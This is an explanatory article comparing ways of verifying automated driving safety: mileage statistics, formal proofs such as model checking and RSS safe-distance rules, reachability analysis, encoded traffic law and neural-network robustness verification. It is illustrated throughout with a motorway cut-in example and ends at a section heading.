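# Verifying the safety of automated driving: proofs, simulation, perception testing and human-factors evidence compared

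## What has to be shown before a car may drive itself

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human supervising. The driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, braking, watching other road users and deciding when to change lane, but not choosing the destination. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vocabulary that most of the industry uses, includes crash avoidance in the task, so a system that steers well but leaves emergency braking to the passenger is not an ADS.

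At Levels 0 to 2 of the taxonomy's six levels, a human drives, with at most some help with steering and speed, and must watch the road throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, the automated driving system (ADS) drives. A Level 3 system may need a person to take over, a Level 4 system needs no one to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers designed it to drive. One feature may be designed for motorway traffic jams and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level of automation and the ODD together as a promise from the developer to the public. That promise also determines how much the developer has to show. A developer who restricts a system to dry motorways in daylight needs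 no evidence about driving through snow, but does need evidence that the system notices when snow begins and responds sensibly.

### The parts of the system, and one cut-in

An automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway when a car in the next lane, moving at 15 m/s, cuts in ahead of it. The gap between them then shrinks by 10 metres every second.

Most descriptions of an automated driving system (ADS) divide its work into five parts. In sensing, cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect raw images and points. Perception turns these into a list of objects, such as a car 20 metres ahead, travelling at 15 m/s and partly across the lane marking. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, including whether that car will complete its lane change or swerve back. Planning chooses the automated car's own path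 and speed. Control converts that choice into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second.

The time an automated car spends on perception, prediction and planning affects how hard it must then brake. If the other car holds its speed, the deceleration that just avoids contact is a = v² / (2(d − vt)), where v is the closing speed, d the gap at the start and t the delay before braking begins. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, a delay of half a second means the automated car has to brake at about 3.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. After a delay of a second and a half it needs 10 m/s², at or beyond what most tyres can deliver on a dry road. The extra second has the same effect on braking whichever step causes it, but the engineer who has to find the fault needs to know which step it was.

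In a modular design, separate teams build these parts and pass defined outputs from one to the next, so an engineer can compare the system's intermediate list of objects with what was really on the road. In an end-to-end design, one neural network (a program with many numerical settings that a computer adjusts using examples) turns sensor data into a path or directly into steering and braking commands. Designers don't have to decide in advance which facts about a scene matter, but they lose the natural places to inspect the system, because the network need not produce a list of objects. Many designs fall between the two, with modules that developers train together.

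### Verification and validation

Suppose the developer requires the ADS to avoid touching any car that cuts in at least 20 metres ahead. Verification checks whether the system meets this requirement, while validation checks whether the requirement, and the system built to it, are adequate for real use.

A system can pass the first check and fail the second if the written requirement has a gap. Drivers on this motorway may often cut in at 12 metres, or the requirement may mention cars but overlook motorcycles, or a van with a trailer that is still half in the next lane. Checking the system against the requirement won't uncover such a gap, so somebody has to observe the traffic on the road. The right distance also depends on the ODD, since 20 metres may be a reasonable figure in dry weather but a poor one in rain, when the same tyres brake less well.

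End-to-end designs are harder to verify because they leave the developer fewer intermediate requirements to check. The developer can still state what the whole car must do, but learns less from each failed test about what to repair.

### Three sources of harm

A failed radar or overheated processor can prevent a car from detecting a vehicle that cuts in. Carmakers have long guarded against this by estimating failure rates, installing a second sensor or brake circuit, and programming the car to detect the fault and stop. ISO 26262 is the standard for this work. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, testimony to the US Congress, Kalra (2017) argued that the standard transfers badly to an ADS. It relies ultimately on a human driver to correct errors, and it works well where engineers can specify the inputs. She thought specifying them was probably impossible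 for the varied, high-speed data that vehicle sensors produce.

An automated car can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. Its sensors and software may all work as designed, yet the car brakes too late because its prediction module treats a slow drift towards the lane marking as ordinary wandering. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that ISO 26262 does not address this kind of risk, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448. Developers who follow ISO 21448 try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown, where a scenario is a description of how a traffic situation unfolds. The unknown ones are much harder to address because a developer cannot write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of.

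People's behaviour also affects safety. A driver with a Level 2 feature may believe that the car is driving itself and look away, although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists monitoring the surroundings as that driver's job. A person in a Level 3 car may be asleep when the system asks for a takeover, the return of the driving task from system to human. Another driver may cut in more boldly because he expects an automated car always to yield. The 2018 edition of SAE International's taxonomy assigns roles by how a system is designed, not by how people behave, so someone who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Assigning responsibility for watching the road doesn't make anyone watch it, so a developer who knows that people's attention drifts has to account for that.

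The boundaries are unclear in practice. If low sun blinds a camera, one engineer will call it a sensor failure and another will call it a design flaw, because the car should have had a second kind of sensor. The distinction is still useful because the remedies and the evidence differ. For example, the failure rate of radar units can't be used to judge whether the prediction module handles lane changes correctly.

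### Why test driving cannot settle the matter before release

Proving that an automated car is safe would require showing that it performs well across the full range of conditions in which it is to drive. Kalra considered a short road test like the one human drivers take to get their licences. Such a test can demonstrate basic skills in regular traffic, but not performance across that full range.

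A longer test drive can provide real statistical evidence of safety, but the distance required is a problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of p at 95% confidence, a tester needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would get through it without a death at most 5% of the time:

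(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. With p = 1.09 / 100,000,000, the answer is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easy version, in which nobody dies. It is also a severe test for a good system. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance, since it would still expect one and a half deaths over the distance. If one death does occur, the same method calls for roughly 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Kalra and Paddock also put two harder questions, and repeated all three for injuries and for crashes of any kind that reach the police:

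| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a drive with no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than that of human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

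No test fleet can reach the figures in the first column. Those in the other two are more attainable, and a developer can learn something about minor crashes before release. But the rate of minor crashes may not be a good predictor of deaths. A system could be excellent at avoiding scraped bumpers in car parks and still misjudge a slow car on a motorway.

The benchmark varies by year and by place. The US fatality rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell back to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, so the RAND figure still holds almost exactly for the country as a whole. It may not hold for a particular state. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, which would make the required distance about 640 million and 190 million miles respectively.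 Kalra and Paddock chose the national rate because they had in mind a car that can drive everywhere, but a system whose ODD is the motorway ought to be measured against a motorway benchmark.

Test miles also differ in how much evidence they provide. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a fleet repeatedly covers the same quiet highways, the value of each further mile drops quickly. A car could drive for months in light traffic without meeting one hard cut-in, so its clean record would show only that it can handle easy driving.

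Road data is still useful once the cars are in service. Americans drive nearly 8 billion miles a day, so they cover 275 million in about fifty minutes, and Kalra expected that widespread use would make safety easy to demonstrate. But that evidence arrives after the public has taken the risk. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, very close to the RAND distance. Those miles do not pass the RAND test, because at least one death has occurred in a crash that involved a Waymo car. The Tucson.com article *Data* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of one in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also covers city streets, so it leaves out cut-ins at motorway speed.

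### What a software change does to the evidence

The derivation assumes that p is constant over the whole distance, which is reasonable for one unchanged system on one kind of road. But developers keep correcting faults in an ADS and retraining its networks on new data, and each new version has its own p.

On a strict reading, the mileage count restarts at zero with each new software version. Waymo's fleet added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If one version had driven all of them without a death, that would exclude only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. A test fleet of 100 cars with a new version every month would cover about 1.8 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, that would exclude only rates above 150 times the human one.

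In practice, developers keep the test miles driven before a software update, and often that is sensible. An engineer who changes the colour of a warning light has good reason to keep them, but one who retrains the perception network has much less, because retraining can change how the network responds to objects the team never meant to affect. Either way, the team can justify reusing the old evidence only if it knows what the change did, which can't be learned from the old miles. Zhao and colleagues list as an open question whether every major or minor update requires repeating earlier tests.

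A partial solution is to run the software while a human drives. Kalra described Tesla's plan, announced in 2016, for a "shadow mode" in which the system makes decisions that the car does not carry out, and engineers compare them with the human driver's. A large fleet of customers' cars could gather such comparisons in weeks, at no added risk. Kalra added that the method itself still needed validation, and the cut-in shows one reason. If the shadow system would have braked a second before the human did, the sensors still record only what followed from the human's driving. Finding out how the system's own drive would have ended requires a closed-loop test, in which its actions change what it senses next.

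### Five questions about the same cut-in

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods beside test driving, simulation and mathematical analysis among them, and that some uncertainty would remain even so. Applied to the car at 25 m/s and the slower one that cuts in, the main kinds of evidence address different questions:

- Proof: if both cars keep within stated limits on braking and reaction time, is there any gap and any pair of speeds in a defined set for which the planned response ends in a collision?
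- Simulation: over many thousands of artificial cut-ins, with gaps and speeds as varied as on real roads, how often does the system crash?
- Perception test: how soon after the other car starts to move across does the vehicle report it, and how far off are the reported distance and speed?
- Human experiment: how quickly would an attentive driver have braked in the same situation, and how long would a distracted passenger need to take over?
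- Fleet record: how many such cut-ins have cars with this system met in service, and how many ended in damage or injury?

These kinds of evidence depend on one another. A proof about braking assumes that the car has measured the gap and the speeds correctly, which only a perception test can check. A simulation of cars cutting in has to be based on observations of real drivers on the road. Only fleet data count real injuries, and they can be collected only after the injuries happen.

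## Mathematical proofs about driving decisions

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a defined set. A proof about cut-ins can cover every gap up to 200 metres and every speed up to 40 m/s, including combinations nobody would have thought to try, whereas staging a thousand cut-ins tests only a thousand combinations. The proof applies only to the model, so it takes other kinds of evidence to show whether real brakes and drivers behave as the model assumes.

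### The ingredients of a proof

To prove a planner safe, an engineer starts with a specification, an exact statement of the property the system must have. For example, the specification could be "the distance between the automated car's front bumper and the other car's rear bumper is always greater than zero", whereas "drive safely" is too vague to prove.

Next, the engineer needs a model of the automated car that specifies how its speed and position follow from the planner's commands, how hard it can brake, and how long the brakes take to act. The engineer also needs a model of other road users. This model usually covers a range of possible behaviour rather than a forecast, so it allows the car that cuts in to brake at any rate up to 8 m/s² at any moment.

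The last step is to show that no behaviour in the model breaks the specification. If some behaviour does, many tools return a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in the forbidden state. Engineers often value counterexamples as much as proofs because they show what to repair.

### Checking every state of the decision logic

Some driving decisions resemble the logic of a lift or a railway signal, where the system is always in one of a limited number of modes and events move it from one to another. Model checking suits this kind of software. A model checker begins at the starting state and repeatedly works out which states could come next until it finds no new ones, checking each against the specification.

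In his doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) applied formal methods to existing software. While working at Zenseact, an automated driving company, he examined the component that manages the car's modes during an automated lane change. One requirement was that the car must always move to the side it has indicated. He translated the code by hand into two formal models and ran a different checking tool on each. Both tools found a sequence of events that broke the requirement, and reviews and simulation then confirmed a bug in the code.

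The method becomes harder to apply as software grows. A component with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million possible states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Speeds and distances add even more because they vary continuously, so Selvaraj had to replace them with a few discrete decisions. He also concluded that translating code by hand would not scale and could introduce errors, so he tried two algorithms that build a model automatically by feeding inputs to the software and recording the outputs. One failed on the lane-change component and the other succeeded, but he did not verify the model it learnt.

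He also tried the more direct approach of proving properties of source code. He rewrote the component from MATLAB into SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools, and gave each routine a contract stating what must be true before and after it runs. The tools ruled out errors such as division by zero without extra effort. They could not prove some of the contracts about lane changes, and gave little indication of whether the code or the contract was at fault. Even a complete proof would have applied only to the rewritten program, not the original.

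This is about as close as published work comes to a proof about the code in a car on sale. Selvaraj judged that formal verification was not established practice in the car industry, although makers of aircraft and railway systems had used it successfully.

### Proving a braking controller

Braking behind another car involves infinitely many combinations of gap and speed, so a program can't visit them one by one. Theorem proving replaces the search with deduction from axioms. Selvaraj used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove has this form:

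start → [(surroundings; controller; motion)*] safe

In words, if the starting conditions hold, the car ends up in a safe state whatever happens within the model. In each cycle, the surroundings do something, the controller chooses an acceleration, and the car moves. This cycle can repeat any number of times.

Because the number of repetitions has no limit, the engineer needs a loop invariant, a condition that stays true from one repetition to the next. For the cut-in, it might be "the gap is large enough for the automated car to stop behind the other car". The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that if it holds before a repetition it also holds afterwards, and that the cars are not touching whenever it holds. Finding an invariant that meets all three conditions takes skill, and the prover helps by showing which branch of a failed attempt remains open.

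Selvaraj proved a safety controller correct. His specification set a critical position and a critical speed (say, the back of a traffic queue and a speed of zero) and required that the car never exceed that speed at or beyond that position. He assumed only that the everyday planner would keep its acceleration requests within fixed limits, so the proof holds for any planner that does, even a learned one. However, he also assumed, and did not prove, that keeping to the critical speed avoids a collision.

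A theorem prover can also certify a bad controller if the model makes driving unrealistically easy. Selvaraj gives the example of a controller that never brakes, in a model where obstacles always move out of the way. No collision occurs in that model, but this doesn't show that the controller is safe. An engineer can also make assumptions that exclude every situation in which the controller would need to act, for example that nobody on a motorway ever cuts in closer than 200 metres. Selvaraj and his co-authors proved conditions that rule out both errors, so an engineer can check these conditions before trusting the result.

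### A safe distance as a formula

A proof of one controller has to be redone when the controller changes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this by applying the proof to a set of rules that any planner can follow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They began with five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and if you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

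The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Suppose the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The automated car takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes until it stops. The distance it needs at the outset is:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the automated car's speed, w is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The automated car's maximum acceleration during that time is a, and the braking it guarantees afterwards is b. B is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

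In the cut-in, the automated car travels at v = 25 m/s and the other car at w = 15 m/s. The automated car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The other car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the automated car covers 12.5 metres during the response time, plus 0.4 metres from accelerating, and then 87.8 metres while braking from 26.5 m/s. The other car stops in 14.1 metres. The required gap is therefore 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 14.1, or about 87 metres.

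The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions for the cut-in at 25 and 15 m/s | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 87 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 57 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 110 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 77 m |
| Other car brakes at 6 m/s² at most instead of 8 | 82 m |
| Other car treated as if it stood still | 101 m |

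Under RSS, a gap shorter than d is dangerous and requires a "proper response", in which the car starts braking within ρ seconds, at a rate of at least b, and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of how to verify and test RSS, treats the rules as an envelope around the planner, so a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits and has to follow the prescribed manoeuvre only when it is too close.

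Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which follows these rules never runs into the one ahead. Because the front car brakes harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the beginning or once both have stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. They extended the argument to the whole journey by induction. The car starts from a safe gap. Each time the gap becomes dangerous, the proper response brings the car to safety or to a standstill without a collision, and the next stretch begins. In dense traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest.

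The first step fails if the automated car's guaranteed braking is stronger than the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the rear car has guaranteed braking of 8 m/s², and the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero. The rear car actually needs about 2.4 metres, because the two cars come closest while both are still moving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critique of RSS, contains a new following-distance equation for edge cases that the original analysis did not cover.

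### Not causing a crash and not being in one

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) restates the RSS rule that a situation is dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. Before the other car cuts in, it may be only 20 metres ahead in the next lane, which RSS does not count as dangerous. Once it cuts in, both distances are too short. The gap is 20 metres when the formula requires 87, although the automated car did nothing to cause this.

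If the other driver holds 15 m/s, and the automated car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the automated car gains 17.5 metres on the other car and misses it by 2.5 metres. If the other driver instead brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as he is in the lane, he stops in about 14 metres, which leaves the automated car about 34 metres to stop in. It would need nearly 52 metres even if it also braked at 8 m/s² after the half-second delay. The cars collide, but the proof still holds because the other driver broke the rule against reckless cut-ins.

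Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. A car in the middle lane with traffic on every side cannot stop a neighbouring car from steering into it, and a system that had to avoid such positions would have to stay parked. They therefore set out to guarantee that the automated car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They modelled this guarantee on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. If everyone followed the rules and stayed within the assumptions, no crashes would happen.

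Not all other drivers follow the rules, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds to a passenger. A proof that somebody else was at fault does not protect a person injured in the collision above. A fleet could satisfy RSS perfectly and still have many crashes if other people found its cars hard to predict.

### Who chooses the numbers

The automated car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, so the proof assumes a maximum braking rate, B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof no longer applies if the car ahead brakes harder than that. A very large B would cover almost every case, but at the extreme the automated car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. They call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness and want regulators to set the values.

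IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must include in a set of common situations. One example is the hardest that a car ahead will brake. The standard doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two developers can both follow it and arrive at following distances as different as 57 and 87 metres.

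The weather makes agreement harder. On ice the automated car might brake at only 1 m/s². If its developer used that figure everywhere, to be safe, the cut-in would require a gap of about 350 metres even on a dry summer day. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* similarly compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement, and concludes that people would not want to use a car built for the worst case. It proposes dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, each with strict bounds on conditions such as slope and grip, and proving safety in each. The distances become reasonable again, but the car has to recognise which set of conditions it is in. If it mistakes a patch of ice for wet asphalt, it will rely on a proof that does not hold on ice.

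RSS is still in use despite these disputes, and the 2026 paper on offloaded services extends it to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle.

### Enclosing every position another car could reach

RSS uses distances fixed in advance by a formula, whereas reachability analysis calculates, while the car is driving, every place that each other road user could occupy over the next few seconds. The automated car may follow a path only if the space it might occupy never overlaps with the space that others might occupy. Althoff and Dolan (2014) set out this condition in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. They included sensor noise and disturbances in the calculation and tried the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

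A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² could have moved between 11 and 16.5 metres after one second, so its possible positions cover 5.5 metres. After three seconds they run from 14 to 58.5 metres, and the car could also have changed lane. If all these positions count as blocked, the region to avoid grows so quickly that soon hardly any path is left.

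Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with this by checking only as much of a plan as the car needs for the moment. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other people will most likely do. The verifier then:

1. calculates all positions that the others could legally reach;
2. finds the last point on the proposed path from which an escape is still certain to exist;
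3. plans an emergency manoeuvre from that point to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place;
4. releases the path up to that point, together with the emergency manoeuvre.

A moment later the planner proposes a new path, and the verifier checks it. If the verifier approves the new path, the car follows it and never uses the old emergency manoeuvre. Otherwise, the car continues along the previously approved path and its emergency manoeuvre, which ends safely. The reasoning resembles the induction behind RSS, since each approved path leads to a state from which the car can stay safe.

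Pek and Althoff tried this on a BMW 7 Series. In some tests they replaced the planner with random steering and acceleration commands, a good way to show that the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the planner.

### The Munich study of online verification

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a fuller version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* describes a module that predicts traffic three to six seconds ahead and works with any standard motion-control program. The module accounts for every movement that each road user could make within the traffic rules. The car may take a route only if it is free of foreseeable collisions and an emergency manoeuvre is ready.

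The team made this fast enough by simplifying how cars and pedestrians move. Their simplified car is more agile than a real one, so the region it can reach contains everywhere the real car could go, and more. A path that avoids this larger region also avoids everywhere the real car could go. The simplification can therefore make the automated car too cautious, but it cannot make it overlook a possible collision as long as the real road user stays within the assumed limits.

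Pek and Althoff give 20 new plans a second as a typical rate for a fast planner, which leaves 50 milliseconds to check each plan. TUM reports that the module evaluates sensor data every millisecond and that the analysis runs in real time. The millisecond is the interval between readings, not the running time of a complete check.

To evaluate the module, the researchers drove an automated vehicle around Munich, recorded the traffic and rebuilt it as a virtual test environment. They had in mind situations such as a junction where a car pulls out without showing which way it will turn, while a pedestrian steps into the road and a cyclist rides on the far side. Althoff reported that in simulation the module prevented accidents, predicted correctly, brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies and did not reduce driving performance. These are the developers' own results, from one city, and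 BMW paid for part of the research. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London, described the guarantee more narrowly, as covering "certain specified road and traffic environments".

The word "legally" in the first step matters a lot for the cut-in. If the rules forbid a driver to pull in 20 metres ahead of a car that is 10 m/s faster, the predicted region need not include that move, and the automated car may be alongside when it happens. The prediction Pek and Althoff use adjusts once a road user misbehaves, but by then the gap may already be too short. They criticise RSS for relying on other people to follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee differs only in degree, since it relies on other people following the law, at least until they visibly break it. They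 also object that RSS lacks a formal specification. *Slow Down, Move Over* has since partly answered that objection by using RSS as a case study in formal verification.

### The charge of excessive caution

A car that prepares for every possibility may be unable to drive in ordinary traffic. Under the first set of assumptions above, RSS requires 62 metres between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, while the two-second rule gives 50. Other drivers will move into the extra space. Each time one does, the automated car has to fall back to restore the gap, and the cars behind it have to brake too.

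The figure drops to 32 metres if the car itself brakes at 6 m/s², so the choice of parameters causes much of the problem. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness a design goal. For example, they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if no other driver has to change speed, because such a car would block traffic in most countries.

Defenders of reachability analysis argue that the car always prepares an emergency manoeuvre but seldom carries it out. Pek and Althoff measured how often their verifier intervened on recorded urban traffic and concluded that it did not make the car overly conservative. This is better evidence than an argument from principle, but drivers in a recording can't react to the automated car, so the test shows more about how often the verifier intervenes than about how traffic copes when it does.

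### Traffic law written in logic

If a proof depends on what others may legally do, somebody has to write the law in a form that a computer can check. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey the attempts. Most use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. A rule for the motorway might read:

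always (a car is ahead in my lane, and it did not cut in during the last 3 seconds → gap ≥ d)

Without the exception, the automated car would break the law whenever another driver cut in. Researchers have used this style to express German motorway rules and parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and later added rules for urban junctions. One group encoded several rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs line by line, and verified the rule on safe distance.

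Traffic law is often deliberately vague. A rule may require a "sufficient" distance and leave the courts to decide what that means. One response is to write the rule in signal temporal logic, which gives a numerical score for compliance. If the required gap is 87 metres, a gap of 90 scores +3 and a gap of 20 scores −67. The score shows how close a car came to a violation, but somebody still has to choose the 87 metres. Another project translates legal text into logic in stages and has legal experts check the result. Others can then inspect the choices made, although a court may later decide differently.

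Rules can also conflict, as when a driver has to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that a planner breaks the less important one. Avoiding a collision, for example, ranks above staying in the lane. Choosing the ranking requires legal and moral judgement, because the logic can only apply a ranking it is given.

Coverage of traffic law remains limited because encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually begin with a subset, and the rules differ between countries. Some recent systems look up the relevant law as the car drives and use a large language model to interpret it, for instance when a school bus ahead has its lights flashing. Manas and colleagues call this approach experimental. It could help with local variation, but a language model's interpretation of a statute is not a proof, and an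 error in that interpretation would affect every later step.

### When the measurements are wrong

All of these methods start from a list of objects with positions and speeds. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* points out that RSS needs correct measurements as well as correct physics. If perception reports the car that cuts in half a second late, the effective response time doubles to one second and the required gap rises from 87 to 110 metres. If it reports the car's speed as 17 m/s instead of 15, the formula gives a gap 4 metres too short. If it misses the car altogether, the planner can't calculate a gap for it.

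Engineers can handle small measurement errors by adding a margin to each measurement, and Pek and Althoff include measurement uncertainty in their predictions. However, they assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and a margin cannot compensate for an object the car has not detected.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in about one hour out of 32,000, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They aim for this rate, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion. But the errors may not be independent. Heavy spray from a lorry can hide a car from a camera and a lidar at the same moment, and the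 second subsystem then adds much less protection than calculated.

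## Mathematical proofs about neural networks that process camera images

In most automated cars, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the gap and speeds that go into a safe-distance rule, so developers want to verify the network too.

A trained network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so its properties can be proved just as those of other software can. The hard part is specifying what to prove. Proving that a network reports every pedestrian requires a definition of which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one, because the person may be far away, half hidden by a van or holding an umbrella. If an engineer could write such a definition, the car could use it directly and would not need a trained network. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) met the same problem with a simpler object in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers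 Using Generative Models*, where they would have had to define every image that looks like a runway.

### What researchers prove instead

Researchers settle for a narrower statement: for every image in a defined set, the network's output stays within certain limits. The set usually surrounds a single photograph. An engineer takes a picture of a stop sign that the network classifies correctly, lets every pixel become slightly brighter or darker, and tries to prove that no such change alters the classification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe this property, local robustness, as the one that researchers study most. For a photograph x₀ and a permitted change ε, it reads:

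if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀, then class(x) = class(x₀)

These proofs rely on a person's label for each photograph, so they don't need a mathematical definition of a stop sign. Each proof covers only one photograph and its near copies, so statistical testing is still needed to estimate how often the network misses signs in new photographs.

ε is also hard to choose. If it is small, the proof covers little more than faint noise. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that no camera could produce. A network might fail on some of those images, but that would not be evidence about how it performs at night.

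### Following a range of inputs through a network

Even tiny changes to a single image produce too many variants to test one by one. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 brightness values. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹²⁸⁸ possible images. Bound propagation instead calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain the network's values for all of them.

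Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a very small network with one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

y = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x)

The simplest method handles each part separately:

1. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so relu(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
2. relu(x) also lies between 0 and 1.
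3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, which gives the range [−1, 1].

This range is correct but too wide. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. Plain intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same x.

To get a better answer, split the range at x = 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on, and keep y as a formula in x on each half:

- From 0 to 0.5, the first term is zero, so y = −x, which runs from 0 down to −0.5.
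- From 0.5 to 1, y = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which runs from −0.5 up to 0.

The true range is [−0.5, 0]. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because plain intervals on the upper half still give [−1, 0.5]. If the specification required that y never exceed 0.2, the formulas would prove that this holds, while plain intervals would be inconclusive.

A network with thousands of ReLUs has far too many possible splits to check, so a method called CROWN first computes limits on the output without splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting formulas back to the input. In the example, relu(2x − 1) is at most x and at least k(2x − 1) for any slope k between 0 and 1. Since relu(x) = x here, y is at most x − x = 0, which is the true maximum, and at least k(2x − 1) − x. A slope of 0 gives a lower limit of −1, but a slope of ½ gives the true minimum, −0.5.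 A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

In larger networks, the bounding lines are usually somewhat loose. A verifier that relies only on these bounds may then return "unknown", but it never reports a proof that does not hold. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and that the work grows exponentially in the worst case.

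### Steering through fog, darkness and low sun

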